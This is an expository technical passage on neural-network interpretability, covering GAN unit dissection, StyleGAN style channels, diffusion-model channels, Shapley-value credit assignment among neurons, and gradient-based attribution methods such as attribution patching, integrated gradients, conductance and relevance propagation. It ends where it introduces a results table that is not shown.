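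Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the units in the fourth layer of a generator of living-room images. For each unit, between five and nine people looked at the highlighted parts of its strongest images and gave a word or two. For 201 of the 512 units, at least half of the answers were the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The automatic labeling method gave confident labels to 154 of these 201 units. 104 of those labels matched the word people had chosen, and most of the rest were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". A second group judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate.

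In the other five cases, people saw only a unit's 20 strongest images, while the method counted pixels in 1,000. One unit highlighted mostly sofas in the top images but mostly ceilings in the larger sample. Here the automatic label may better describe what the unit usually does.

That leaves 47 units, almost a quarter of those that people could name, without a confident label. One of them consistently responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, which the segmentation network has no label for. Even people did not agree on a description of the other 311 units. Some of these may represent several things at once or something hard to put into words, but they may still affect the image. The method works well on units that are easy to name, but these were a minority in this layer.

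The segmentation network's accuracy is a separate problem. In the 2020 paper, its mean IoU against human labels was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. It is also unreliable on images unlike the photographs it was trained on. In bedrooms generated by an older and worse GAN, it labelled some regions "sky", "ground" and "building". Most of these false labels disappeared once Bau and colleagues left out the units associated with unrealistic images. This unreliability could also affect the measured result of an intervention. If ablation distorts a tree so badly that the network no longer recognises it, the count of tree pixels falls to zero although something is still there.

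### Single channels in StyleGAN2

These results come from Progressive GANs that generate scenes. StyleGAN2, a later design, offers another way to intervene. It converts its random numbers z into a second list, w, of 512 numbers. Each layer uses w to compute one style parameter per channel, which scales the weights applied to that channel and so raises or lowers its influence. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) studied the effect of changing a single style parameter while keeping the rest fixed.

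They first looked for channels that affect a single region of the picture. For each channel in each image, they computed a gradient map, which shows how much each part of the image would change if the style parameter changed slightly. In 1,000 images, they compared the most sensitive area with the regions from a segmentation network. A channel counted as locally active if this area overlapped most with the same region in the majority of images, and if the second most common region was at most half as common.

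| Training images | Feature-map channels | Locally active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% |

Most of these channels were in the middle layers, as in the Progressive GANs. On faces, over half of them controlled clothes or hair. The control could be very fine. For the ear, some channels changed its visibility, another its shape, and another whether it had an earring. The researchers themselves judged nine of the ten most localised hair channels to be meaningful, but only four of the ten most localised ear channels.

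Wu and colleagues then started from attributes instead of regions. They took 1,000 generated faces with an attribute such as grey hair and looked for style channels whose values differed strongly and consistently from their average over all faces. They checked the 30 highest-ranked channels by hand. For 16 of 26 attributes, including gender, smiling, lipstick and glasses, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute on its own. For 14 of the 16, the top-ranked channel worked.

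The search found no clean control of this kind for the other ten attributes, such as "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Many of them combine several visible features. Wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each had their own channel, but making a face look younger required changing several channels together. For two of the ten, arched and bushy eyebrows, the search missed channels that the region-based method found.

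A control is less useful if it also changes other attributes. Wu and colleagues measured this with a score called attribute dependency. They changed a face until a classifier's logit for the target attribute had moved by a set amount, then recorded how far the logits for all the other attributes had moved:

mean dependency = E[(1/k) Σ Δlᵢ / σ(lᵢ)]

Here Δlᵢ is the change in the logit of attribute i, σ(lᵢ) is that logit's standard deviation over many generated images, and k is the number of other attributes. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, changing single channels gave lower dependency than two earlier methods, which change many channels at once. Like the segmentation network, the classifiers have biases. For example, the lipstick classifier could miss clearly visible lipstick on a man. Wu and colleagues used changes in the logits instead of yes-or-no answers to reduce this problem.

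These are strong results for control, but unlike ablation, they don't test whether the generator needs a channel. If turning up one channel makes hair grey, that channel can produce grey hair, but the generator may not need it, because other channels might produce the same colour on other faces.

### Later GANs and diffusion models

Several studies have found similar units in GANs. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) reports, based on visual inspection, that single channels control mouth opening, head shape, eye direction and eye size in monkey faces. *Generative Fields* (2025) examined 4,928 style parameters of a StyleGAN2 trained on human faces. Edits of pose and expression depended mainly on a few channels, which were the same across tests.

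*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) describes ablation in a GAN that generates faces. The experimenters grouped filters by their contribution to particular features and removed whole groups. Removing the group for brown hair produced blond people, and removing the one for blond hair produced brunettes. Without the filters for teeth, the generator produced smiles with closed lips. Removing the filters for both eyes and teeth left dark shapes where the eyes should have been.

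This fits the idea that an object is easy to remove when the training images include an alternative to it. Many photographs show closed mouths, but hardly any show a face without eyes. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* attributes the generator's flexibility to adversarial training, since a discriminator can still classify a face with a closed mouth as real. That may be right, but a generator trained by another method on the same photographs would also have had many examples of closed mouths.

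It remains an open question whether the GANs of 2025 described earlier, such as R3GAN, contain comparable units. Hyun and colleagues ablated whole blocks of their transformer-based GAN rather than individual units.

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) stated that the applicability of unit-matching methods to diffusion models "remains unexplored". *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) has since done some of this work, testing five recent text-to-image models built from transformer layers. Two of them, FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.2-klein, are distilled versions that need only a few steps. In every model, a small number of channels have far larger activations than the rest. Setting these channels to zero at all layers and steps severely damaged the images, while zeroing the same number of the weakest channels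 had little effect.

The comparison is not fully controlled, because zeroing the largest channels also disturbs the network much more. The damage could therefore reflect the channels' size and not what they represent. The spatial evidence is less affected by this problem. Turri and colleagues took the 12 largest channels at each layer of FLUX.2-klein and used their maps to split each picture into two regions. At the best layer, the split matched a separate segmentation of the main subject with a mean IoU of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the weakest channels. This resembles the first half of GAN Dissection, except that the channels separate subject from background rather than corresponding to particular objects such as trees.

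They also patched activations between two runs that started from the same noise but had different prompts. When they copied the largest channels from the first run into the second, the second image moved towards the first prompt while keeping much of its original content. They conclude from this that the channels carry meaning. However, the patch included both image-processing and text-processing channels, and the text-processing channels naturally carry information about the prompt.

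Two other studies reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), the size of these activations in SD3 depends mainly on the current denoising step and hardly at all on the text. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that disrupting them in SD3 and Flux degrades fine detail but barely changes what the image shows. The choice of models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because studies on both sides tested versions of Flux. The studies may differ in how many channels they changed, and at which layers. So far, the evidence that these channels affect image quality is stronger than the evidence that they determine image content.

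In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) also looked for neurons tied to a single concept, searching the layers of a diffusion model that connect the prompt to the image. They wanted to train the model to stop producing that concept. They found that the set of relevant neurons changed after every training step. A list of "tree units" therefore describes a network with one particular set of weights, and further training can make the list out of date.

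## Dividing credit among neurons with Shapley values

Ablating one neuron at a time measures what each neuron adds while all the others are still working. A neuron's contribution may differ once some of the others are removed, which is why this test gave the redundant pair described earlier no credit and the jointly necessary pair a total credit of twice the output. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members, averages a neuron's contribution over all possible sets of other neurons still working.

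Trained networks have the same problem as the two-neuron examples. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) ablated rows of the weight matrix at the end of an MLP layer in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. Each row computes one entry of the layer's output, so the rows are not quite neurons. Ablating one row raised the model's loss by 0.0218, and ablating another raised it by 0.0064. Ablating both raised it by 2.04, over 70 times the sum of the two separate increases.

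In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example from GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help to write "Mary". Removing all three lowers "Mary"'s lead over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads roughly triple their contribution. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of a single unit in the intact model, whether of activation, gradient or ablation effect.

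### Averaging over all orderings

Suppose that all neurons start out ablated and we restore them one at a time. A neuron's marginal contribution is the change in the output when its turn comes. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orderings:

φᵢ = E[f(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − f(Sᵢ)]

Here f(S) is the output feature when only the neurons in the set S are active, Sᵢ is the set of neurons restored before neuron i, and E is the average over all orderings, weighted equally.

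Two neurons can be added in only two orders. If y = min(1, a + b), whichever neuron comes first raises the output to 1 and the second changes nothing. If y = ab, the first changes nothing and the second raises the output to 1.

| | a, redundant pair | b, redundant pair | a, necessary pair | b, necessary pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a restored first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b restored first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
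| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The values now sum to the actual output in both cases. With the rest of the model intact, the same calculation assigns the two rows in DNABERT-2 about 1.03 and 1.01 of the 2.04 increase in loss.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the output that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values sum to the output with all neurons active minus the output with none. This is the summing property under another name.
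- **Symmetry:** two neurons that make the same contribution to every set of other neurons receive the same value.
- **Dummy:** a neuron that never changes the output receives zero.
- **Additivity:** if the output is the sum of two quantities, a neuron's value for the sum is the sum of its two values.

The proof breaks any f into a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which equals 1 if every neuron in some team is active and 0 otherwise. For a single team, neurons outside it get nothing by the dummy axiom, and its members get equal shares by symmetry, which total 1 by efficiency. By additivity, a neuron's credit for f is the weighted sum of its shares across teams. For example, if neurons a and b are each either 0 or 1, min(1, a + b) equals a + b − ab. Neuron a gets 1 from a, 0 from b and −½ from −ab, for a total of ½. The equal split within a team is a convention about fairness and may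 not match any division in the network itself.

Twenty neurons have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so researchers sample orderings instead of computing them all. They draw an ordering at random, restore the neurons in that order (or remove them in the reverse order), record each neuron's marginal contribution, and average over many draws. The estimate is unbiased, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orderings. In the redundant pair, if neuron a comes first in six of ten sampled orderings, the estimates are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for the other neuron. Efficiency still holds exactly, because the contributions within each ordering sum to the full output.

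### Pairwise interactions

The value of ½ for every neuron in the table hides the difference between redundancy and joint necessity. A third formula, y = (a + b)/2, would also give ½ and ½, with the neurons acting independently. The pairwise interaction distinguishes all three:

I = f(both) − f(a only) − f(b only) + f(neither)

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the redundant pair, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the necessary pair, and 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 for the independent one. The signs are the reverse of those in the earlier formula, which measured how far the output fell under ablation. With two neurons, the Shapley value is what a neuron does alone plus half of the interaction:

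φₐ = f(a only) − f(neither) + ½I

In the redundant pair this is 1 − ½, and in the necessary pair it is 0 + ½.

Interactions with the same sign can reflect different relationships. In the language model SmolLM2-1.7B, Tzanakakis and colleagues found that removing one row raised the loss by 287.2%, removing another raised it by 2.2%, and removing both raised it by only 2.1%. If performance is the loss with its sign reversed, the interaction is strongly positive, as in the necessary pair, but here the model still performs well with both rows removed. The first row may counteract something harmful in the second, though Tzanakakis and colleagues propose no mechanism. Within this pair, the Shapley values would be 143.6 and −141.5 percentage points, and neither matches the effect of removing that row alone.

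In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive the same four-term formula for activation patching and apply it to the GPT-2 heads that complete the sentence about Mary and John. One backup head had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the main heads were removed, a sign of redundancy. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble the main heads had interactions of at most 0.02 with them. The researchers also paired one group of heads with the earlier heads that supply it with information. All 36 pairs interacted in the opposite direction from redundancy, so each head was less useful without the other. Labels such as "backup" therefore need to be checked for each pair of heads.

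It is unclear how common large interactions are among individual neurons. Yavuz found few in the groups of 12 neurons described earlier, and *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that interactions between important neurons in two language models were noisy and did not add up to a consistent correction. In DNABERT-2, by contrast, Tzanakakis and colleagues fitted a model to the effects of ablating various combinations drawn from ten rows. Adding terms for the 45 pairs of rows raised the share of variance the model explained in new combinations from 58% to 79%.

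A network with 1,987 units has nearly two million pairs, and each interaction can also change with the state of the other units. If researchers already know which components to suspect, they can reduce the computation by asking a narrower question. The method of Gong and colleagues removes the three main heads and then ranks every other head by how much its ablation effect has grown. This growth reflects all the interactions between that head and the removed set, including those of more than two heads, but measuring it takes only two ablated runs per candidate, plus two shared reference runs. The ranking placed a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, the method depends on removing the right set first. When it started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure averaged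 40%.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, were the first to compute these values for a large convolutional network. They studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (each filter produces one channel, so it counts as a neuron here). They used the network's accuracy as f and ablated a filter by replacing its output with its mean activation.

Besides sampling, they reduced the computation in two ways. The first was to stop early. They removed filters one by one in a random order, and once accuracy fell below a threshold, they counted all remaining contributions as zero. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3, so stopping early saves roughly 90% of the computation.

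The second was to concentrate on filters that might or might not belong in the top 100, since Ghorbani and Zou did not need precise values for all 17,216. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and samples a filter only while its interval contains the current 100th-highest value. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the method needed 8.7% as many samples as ordinary sampling and produced a nearly identical ranking (a rank correlation of 0.988). Even so, the computation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

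Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Shapley values also identified filters important to a single class better than one-at-a-time ablation did. These tests used held-out images, but they measured the same kind of damage as the Shapley values do. They show that the method finds filters whose removal lowers accuracy, but they don't show that it divides credit correctly.

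Ghorbani and Zou ran a more practical test on the smaller network, a gender classifier that was much less accurate on the faces of black women. They computed each filter's contribution to accuracy on a balanced set of faces and removed the filters whose contributions were most negative. Without retraining, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 81.9% on black women and from 84.9% to 91.7% on the balanced set overall.

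The fragility that makes early stopping possible also changes what the Shapley values mean. If each two-neuron example were part of a network that works normally until 10% of its neurons are removed and then fails completely, the two pairs would no longer receive equal values. A neuron from the redundant pair earns credit only if its partner is removed first and both are removed before the failure, which happens in about 0.5% of orderings. A neuron from the necessary pair earns credit if it is removed before both its partner and the failure, which happens in about 9.5%. The redundant pair therefore gets almost nothing, much as it did under one-at-a-time ablation. Real networks fail less abruptly, but averaging over orderings may correct for redundancy far less in a large, fragile network than in a small example.

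### A contribution map for every filter

Ghorbani and Zou gave each filter one number per task. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues extended the method to outputs with many parts, such as the pixels of an image. They compute each filter's Shapley value separately for every pixel, which gives a map the size of the image that they call a Shapley mode. By the efficiency axiom, the maps sum to the image minus the network's output when every filter is off.

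They applied this to a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, that they had trained on photographs of celebrities. Its generator has 1,987 filters in six layers. For each filter, they computed a map in red, green and blue for 32 generated faces, ablating filters by setting them to zero. Filters in the first layer affected large facial structures, and filters in later layers affected edges and textures. The three filters in the last layer each produced one colour. If the red filter comes late in an ordering, the filters before it cannot affect the red part of the image until it is added, so the other filters must share the credit for red with it.

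To find filters that work together, Dixit and colleagues correlated the filters' maps and used an algorithm to find densely connected groups in the network of correlations. They ignored the sign of the correlations, so a filter that darkens hair and one that lightens it, whose maps are opposites, could end up in the same group.

They then removed whole groups, which changed the hair colour, closed the lips over missing teeth or left dark shapes instead of eyes. The maps led to groups with recognisable functions, which is good evidence that the maps contain useful information. Removing groups reveals less about how they relate to each other. When brown hair replaces blond, the brown-hair filters may be a backup that was inactive until then, or they may have been active all along but overridden by the blond-hair filters. Measuring interactions between the two groups could help distinguish these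 explanations. Dixit and colleagues note that their method can measure pairwise interactions, but they leave this to future work.

They did not test their claim that adversarial training explains why most lesioned faces stay realistic, because they had no generator trained without a discriminator for comparison. The adversarial objective scores images from the complete generator and does not directly reward realism after damage, so any benefit would have to be indirect. For example, adversarial training might arrange the activations so that even unusual combinations produce plausible faces. The dark eyes are some evidence against a general effect of this kind, since a discriminator should learn to reject a face without eyes.

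Dixit and colleagues also mention the simpler explanation given earlier, that hair colour and smiles have natural substitutes and eyes do not. To compare the two explanations, one could train a generator with the same layers to reconstruct the same photographs, remove comparable groups and score the realism of the results. Removing random groups of the same size would show how much damage to expect from any lesion.

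### From filters to experts

Dixit and colleagues also studied a small classifier of handwritten digits, with 200 neurons in its hidden layer. When training penalised large weights, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance. Without the penalty, accuracy fell only to 50%, so the classifier's accuracy depended on more neurons.

Their largest model was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight subnetworks called experts, and the model selects two of them for each token. Dixit and colleagues estimated the contributions of all 256 experts to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 orderings, which took just under nine days on one A100, a data-centre GPU, even with the weights reduced to 4-bit precision. That is about three seconds for each of roughly 256,000 ablated versions of the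 model. An expert contains thousands of neurons, so analysing single neurons at the same rate would take far too long to be practical.

One expert in the first layer was important for every task. Removing it cut the average accuracy, normally 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. The model normally solved about 65% of a separate set of school mathematics problems. Removing the 40 experts that contributed most to arithmetic reduced its accuracy on these problems to zero, while removing the 70 that contributed least lowered it by only 14%.

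Dixit and colleagues interpret the small loss from removing 70 experts as a possible sign of redundancy. The Shapley values cannot confirm this, since an expert's value may be low because it does little or because others can do the same job. For example, if any one of ten experts could do a job alone, each would receive a tenth of the credit.

### Faster estimators in 2025 and 2026

Most recent estimators work on any function of a set. The set's members may be words in a prompt, training examples or, as *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes, components of a model. Estimators that do more than average over orderings usually assume that the function has some simple structure.

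*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) assumes that when a large group of units interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. The method runs the model with random sets of units switched off and trains a collection of decision trees to predict the output from which units are off. It then extracts the main interactions from the trees and uses standard formulas to convert them into Shapley values or pairwise interactions. In tests on input words and image patches, it needed about a tenth as many model runs as its predecessor, SPEX, for equally accurate predictions.

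Butler and colleagues also applied it to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, three layers at a time, to decide which heads to remove. The pruned model answered multiple-choice history questions more accurately than it did when a purely additive method chose the heads. Interactions within a layer accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers. The method works less well when a large group interacts but its subgroups do not. If the trees predict the model poorly, the interactions they yield may also be wrong.

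A cruder shortcut ignores interactions among three or more units. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores each attention head by its individual term plus half of each pairwise interaction with the other heads, which extends the two-neuron formula to more units. However, it computes these terms from the entropy of the heads' attention patterns rather than from ablation, so the scores do not measure a head's effect on the output.

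*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes OddSHAP, a method that fits only the "odd" part of the function. This part depends on the difference between the output with a given set of units active and the output with every unit switched to the opposite state. The Shapley value depends only on this part. For both the redundant and the necessary pair, the output with both neurons active minus the output with neither is 1, and the output with only a minus the output with only b is 0. The two pairs therefore have the same odd part and differ only in the part that OddSHAP leaves out. Finding out whether two neurons are redundant requires measuring their interaction separately.

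## Estimating each neuron's effect from gradients

Ablating neurons one at a time takes one run of the network per neuron, and estimating Shapley values takes many more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. They count each neuron once per position because its effect can differ between positions. Gradients take much less computation. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, can start from an output feature instead of the training loss. One backward pass then gives the slope of that feature with respect to every activation in the network.

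A gradient only measures the effect of a very small change in an activation, while ablation may change the activation a lot. The methods below differ in how they use gradients to estimate the effect of ablation.

### Activation times gradient

The simplest approach is to assume that the slope stays the same all the way to zero. If f is the output feature and a is the neuron's activation, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

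f(0) ≈ f(a) − a · ∂f/∂a

so ablating the neuron to zero should lower the output by about a · ∂f/∂a. This score is activation times gradient. The neuron in an earlier example had an activation of 3 and added 10 tree pixels per unit of activation, so its score is 30, which is exactly what ablation removes. The estimate is always exact when the output is a straight-line function of the activation.

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, makes the same estimate for a patch from another input. If the neuron's activation on that input is a′, then

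f(a′) − f(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

with the slope taken from the original input. Patching in an activation of 5 should therefore add 20 tree pixels. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the slopes, for all neurons at once.

In the redundant pair, y = min(1, a + b), both activations are 1, so the sum is 2. Changing either neuron slightly leaves the output at 1, so both score 0. In the necessary pair, y = ab, the slope with respect to each neuron is the other's activation, which is 1, so both score 1. Ablating the neurons one at a time gives the same results.

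### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate can also be wrong about the effect of the ablation itself. Suppose y = min(1, a) and a is 2. Ablating the neuron removes the whole output, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the score is zero. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) uses an example of this kind to explain saturation, where an output depends on a neuron but no longer responds to small changes in it. The score can also be too high. If y = max(0, a − 1) and a is 1.1, ablation reduces the output by only 0.1, but the slope is 1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the true effect.

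Kramár and colleagues found saturation in attention heads. A head compares a "query" from one position with "keys" from others, and a softmax function turns the results into weights that sum to 1. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change to the query barely changes it, although a query from another prompt might change it completely. To fix this, they compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for later steps. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

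They also found that attribution patching misses neurons whose direct effect nearly cancels their indirect effect through later layers, as can happen when later layers compensate. For example, if the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To catch such neurons, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They call this GradDrop. If the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1. In an 11-layer model, the averaged score would be about 0.11. This is large enough for the neuron to be noticed, though its closeness to the true effect of 0.1 is a coincidence.

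Kramár and colleagues highlight three of the worst misses that GradDrop corrected. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

AtP\*, their improved method, combines the two remedies. They recommend using it as a filter that ranks all components by estimated effect. Patching the components in that order then measures their actual effects and reveals any that were overestimated. In their tests, plain attribution patching found the important components more efficiently than every alternative they compared it with, and AtP\* did even better.

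### Integrated gradients

Saturation is a problem because the slope at a single point can be unrepresentative. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual values. The method was originally for inputs such as pixels, but the formula is the same if we treat the neurons of one layer as the inputs:

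IGᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂aᵢ dα

Here aᵢ′ is the baseline activation of neuron i. The slope is measured at a′ + α(a − a′), so as α goes from 0 to 1, all the neurons move together from their baselines to their actual activations.

With a baseline of zero, both neurons in the two-neuron example have an activation of α along the path. In the redundant pair, their sum is 2α. The slope is therefore 1 until α reaches ½, and 0 after that:

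∫₀^½ 1 dα + ∫_½^1 0 dα = ½

In the necessary pair, the slope with respect to a is b, which equals α:

∫₀¹ α dα = ½

Each neuron now gets ½ in both cases, and the scores add up to the output of 1. Integrated gradients scores always add up to the change in f between the two ends of the path. In the redundant pair, the slope is undefined at α = ½, but a single point doesn't affect the integral. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that for networks with ReLU and max functions, the scores agree with those of smoothed versions of the same networks.

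The Shapley values were also ½, but the two methods don't always give the same values. For y = ab² with both activations at 1, integrated gradients gives ⅓ to a and ⅔ to b, while the Shapley values are ½ each because removing either neuron removes the whole output. Shapley values depend on the output when each neuron is either fully on or fully off, while integrated gradients depends on the slopes when all the neurons are partly on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that integrated gradients does not measure interactions, and the Shapley value doesn't either.

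In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps, each of which needs its own backward pass. With five steps (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), each neuron gets 0.4 in the redundant pair and 0.6 in the necessary pair, so the totals are 0.8 and 1.2 instead of 1. Comparing the total with the actual change in the output takes little compute and can reveal numerical error, but it misses errors in individual scores that cancel out. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites a finding that 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the integral.

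The scores depend on the choice of baseline, however many steps are used. If both neurons start from ½ instead of zero, the redundant pair's output is already 1 at the start, so both neurons score 0. In the necessary pair, both score 0.375. A common baseline for images is an all-black image. Black pixels then always score zero, even if the network relies on them, because they match the baseline. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* called the choice of baseline an open research question.

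### Conductance

There are several ways to apply this idea to a hidden neuron. If only that neuron moves from zero to its actual activation and the others stay where they are, the integral is simply the effect of ablating it. The whole layer can also move in a straight line, as above. Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed a third way, called conductance. They move the network's input x from a baseline x′ to its actual value and let the hidden neurons respond as they normally would:

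Cond = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂a)(∂a/∂xᵢ) dα

The first slope is the neuron's influence on the output, and the second is the influence of input i on the neuron. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this is the same as integrating gradients along the path that the hidden activations follow:

Cond = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂a)(da/dα) dα

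A neuron therefore receives credit only while its activation is changing. Suppose that as an image brightens from black, neuron a rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path and neuron b does the same during the second half. In the redundant pair, a gets all the credit, because the output has already reached 1 when b starts to rise. In the necessary pair, b gets all the credit, because a has no influence while b is zero. These scores match those in the Shapley calculation when a comes first in the ordering. They still sum to 1, but they depend on the order in which the neurons switch on as the image brightens, and a half-dark image may be unlike anything in the training data.

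Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes conductance as an integral over a straight line in the neuron's own activation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several variants, including one that averages the neuron's slope along the input path and multiplies it by the neuron's total change. The result is close to conductance if the neuron changes at a steady rate. In the redundant pair just described, this variant would give ½ to each neuron instead of 1 and 0.

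Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception image classifier, using 100 photographs. For each photograph, they took the ten filters with the highest scores, ablated them one at a time, and compared the scores with the resulting falls in the output. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.07 for activation alone and 0.92 for activation times gradient. They caution that this test favours activation times gradient, since ablating a single filter is much like measuring a slope. Activation times gradient is also derived to estimate the effect of ablation, whereas conductance divides up the whole output. Each method was tested on its own ten highest-scoring filters, so the correlations are not based on the same set of filters.

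Conductance did better in other tests. Ablating the filters with the highest conductance changed the classifier's answer after 3.7 filters on average. The researchers also trained small classifiers to distinguish five kinds of object using the activations of a few selected filters. With five filters, choosing them by conductance gave an average accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 56.9% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%.

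The sample was small because the original implementation of conductance was slow. Shrikumar and colleagues' version needs only standard gradient operations. Working out how much of each input's credit flows through each neuron can still take a lot of computation, probably because the usual software is designed to compute gradients of one output at a time, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) suggests.

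### Relevance propagation and RelP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the output feature, called its relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time, without integration. It divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 8 adds contributions of 3 and 1, the inputs receive 6 and 2. In a network made only of such sums, the result equals activation times gradient.

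Other operations need special rules. Many networks divide a layer's activations by a measure of their overall size, and activation times gradient can go badly wrong for this operation. For example, suppose a layer has activations of 3 and 4 and divides both by their combined length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. Its first output is 3/5 = 0.6. Activation times gradient gives 0.384 to the first activation and −0.384 to the second, because raising the second would increase the length and so reduce the output. The scores sum to zero even though the output is 0.6. If we treat the length as a constant 5, the first activation gets 0.6 and the second gets 0.

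Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine such rules with attribution patching. They replace the slope with a coefficient ρ from relevance propagation:

RelP score = (a′ − a) · ρ

The network runs forward as usual, and only the backward pass changes. It treats certain terms as constants, or "freezes" them, at their values on the original input:

- **Normalisation:** the measure of size by which the layer divides its activations.
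- **Gates in activation functions:** some common nonlinearities multiply a number x by a gate that depends on x. The rule freezes the gate and lets relevance pass through x.
- **Attention weights:** relevance passes through the information that a head moves, but not through the decision about where to move it from. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this rule but did not use it in their experiments. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, did.

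Many recent language models also multiply two numbers in their MLP layers. Activation times gradient gives the full product to each factor, as it did for y = ab, so the scores add up to twice the output. The half rule divides both scores by two, so a and b each get half the product.

With these rules, the scores add up to the same total at every layer. Freezing the nonlinear terms leaves only weighted sums and products. In a weighted sum, each activation's exact share of the result is its value times its weight, and the half rule gives exact shares for products. Each step therefore passes back as much relevance as it receives. Arora and colleagues prove this for models like Llama 3 with a baseline of zero. The totals match only if the layers add no constants, since constants would take some of the relevance. In a transformer, the total must also include whatever the residual stream carries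 past the layer's neurons. If the score instead compares two inputs, the total may not match the actual change in output, because the frozen terms would differ between the inputs.

Scores can add up to the correct total and still be divided incorrectly. One way to build min(1, a + b) is as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When a and b are both 1, the ReLU outputs zero, so both neurons score 0 and the entire output is attributed to the constant 1. Another way is to multiply a + b by a gate that equals 1 when a + b ≤ 1 and 1/(a + b) otherwise. For the same inputs, the gate is ½, and if we hold it fixed, each neuron scores ½. The two networks compute the same function, but their neurons get different scores. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) notes that LRP was not designed to rule this out, whereas integrated gradients gives inputs the same scores in any two networks that compute the same function.

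Freezing attention weights also has a drawback. If a neuron matters only because it changes where a later head attends, the estimate leaves out that effect.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, with the two names swapped in the second sentence of each pair. The table gives each estimate's correlation with real patching for four of their eight models.

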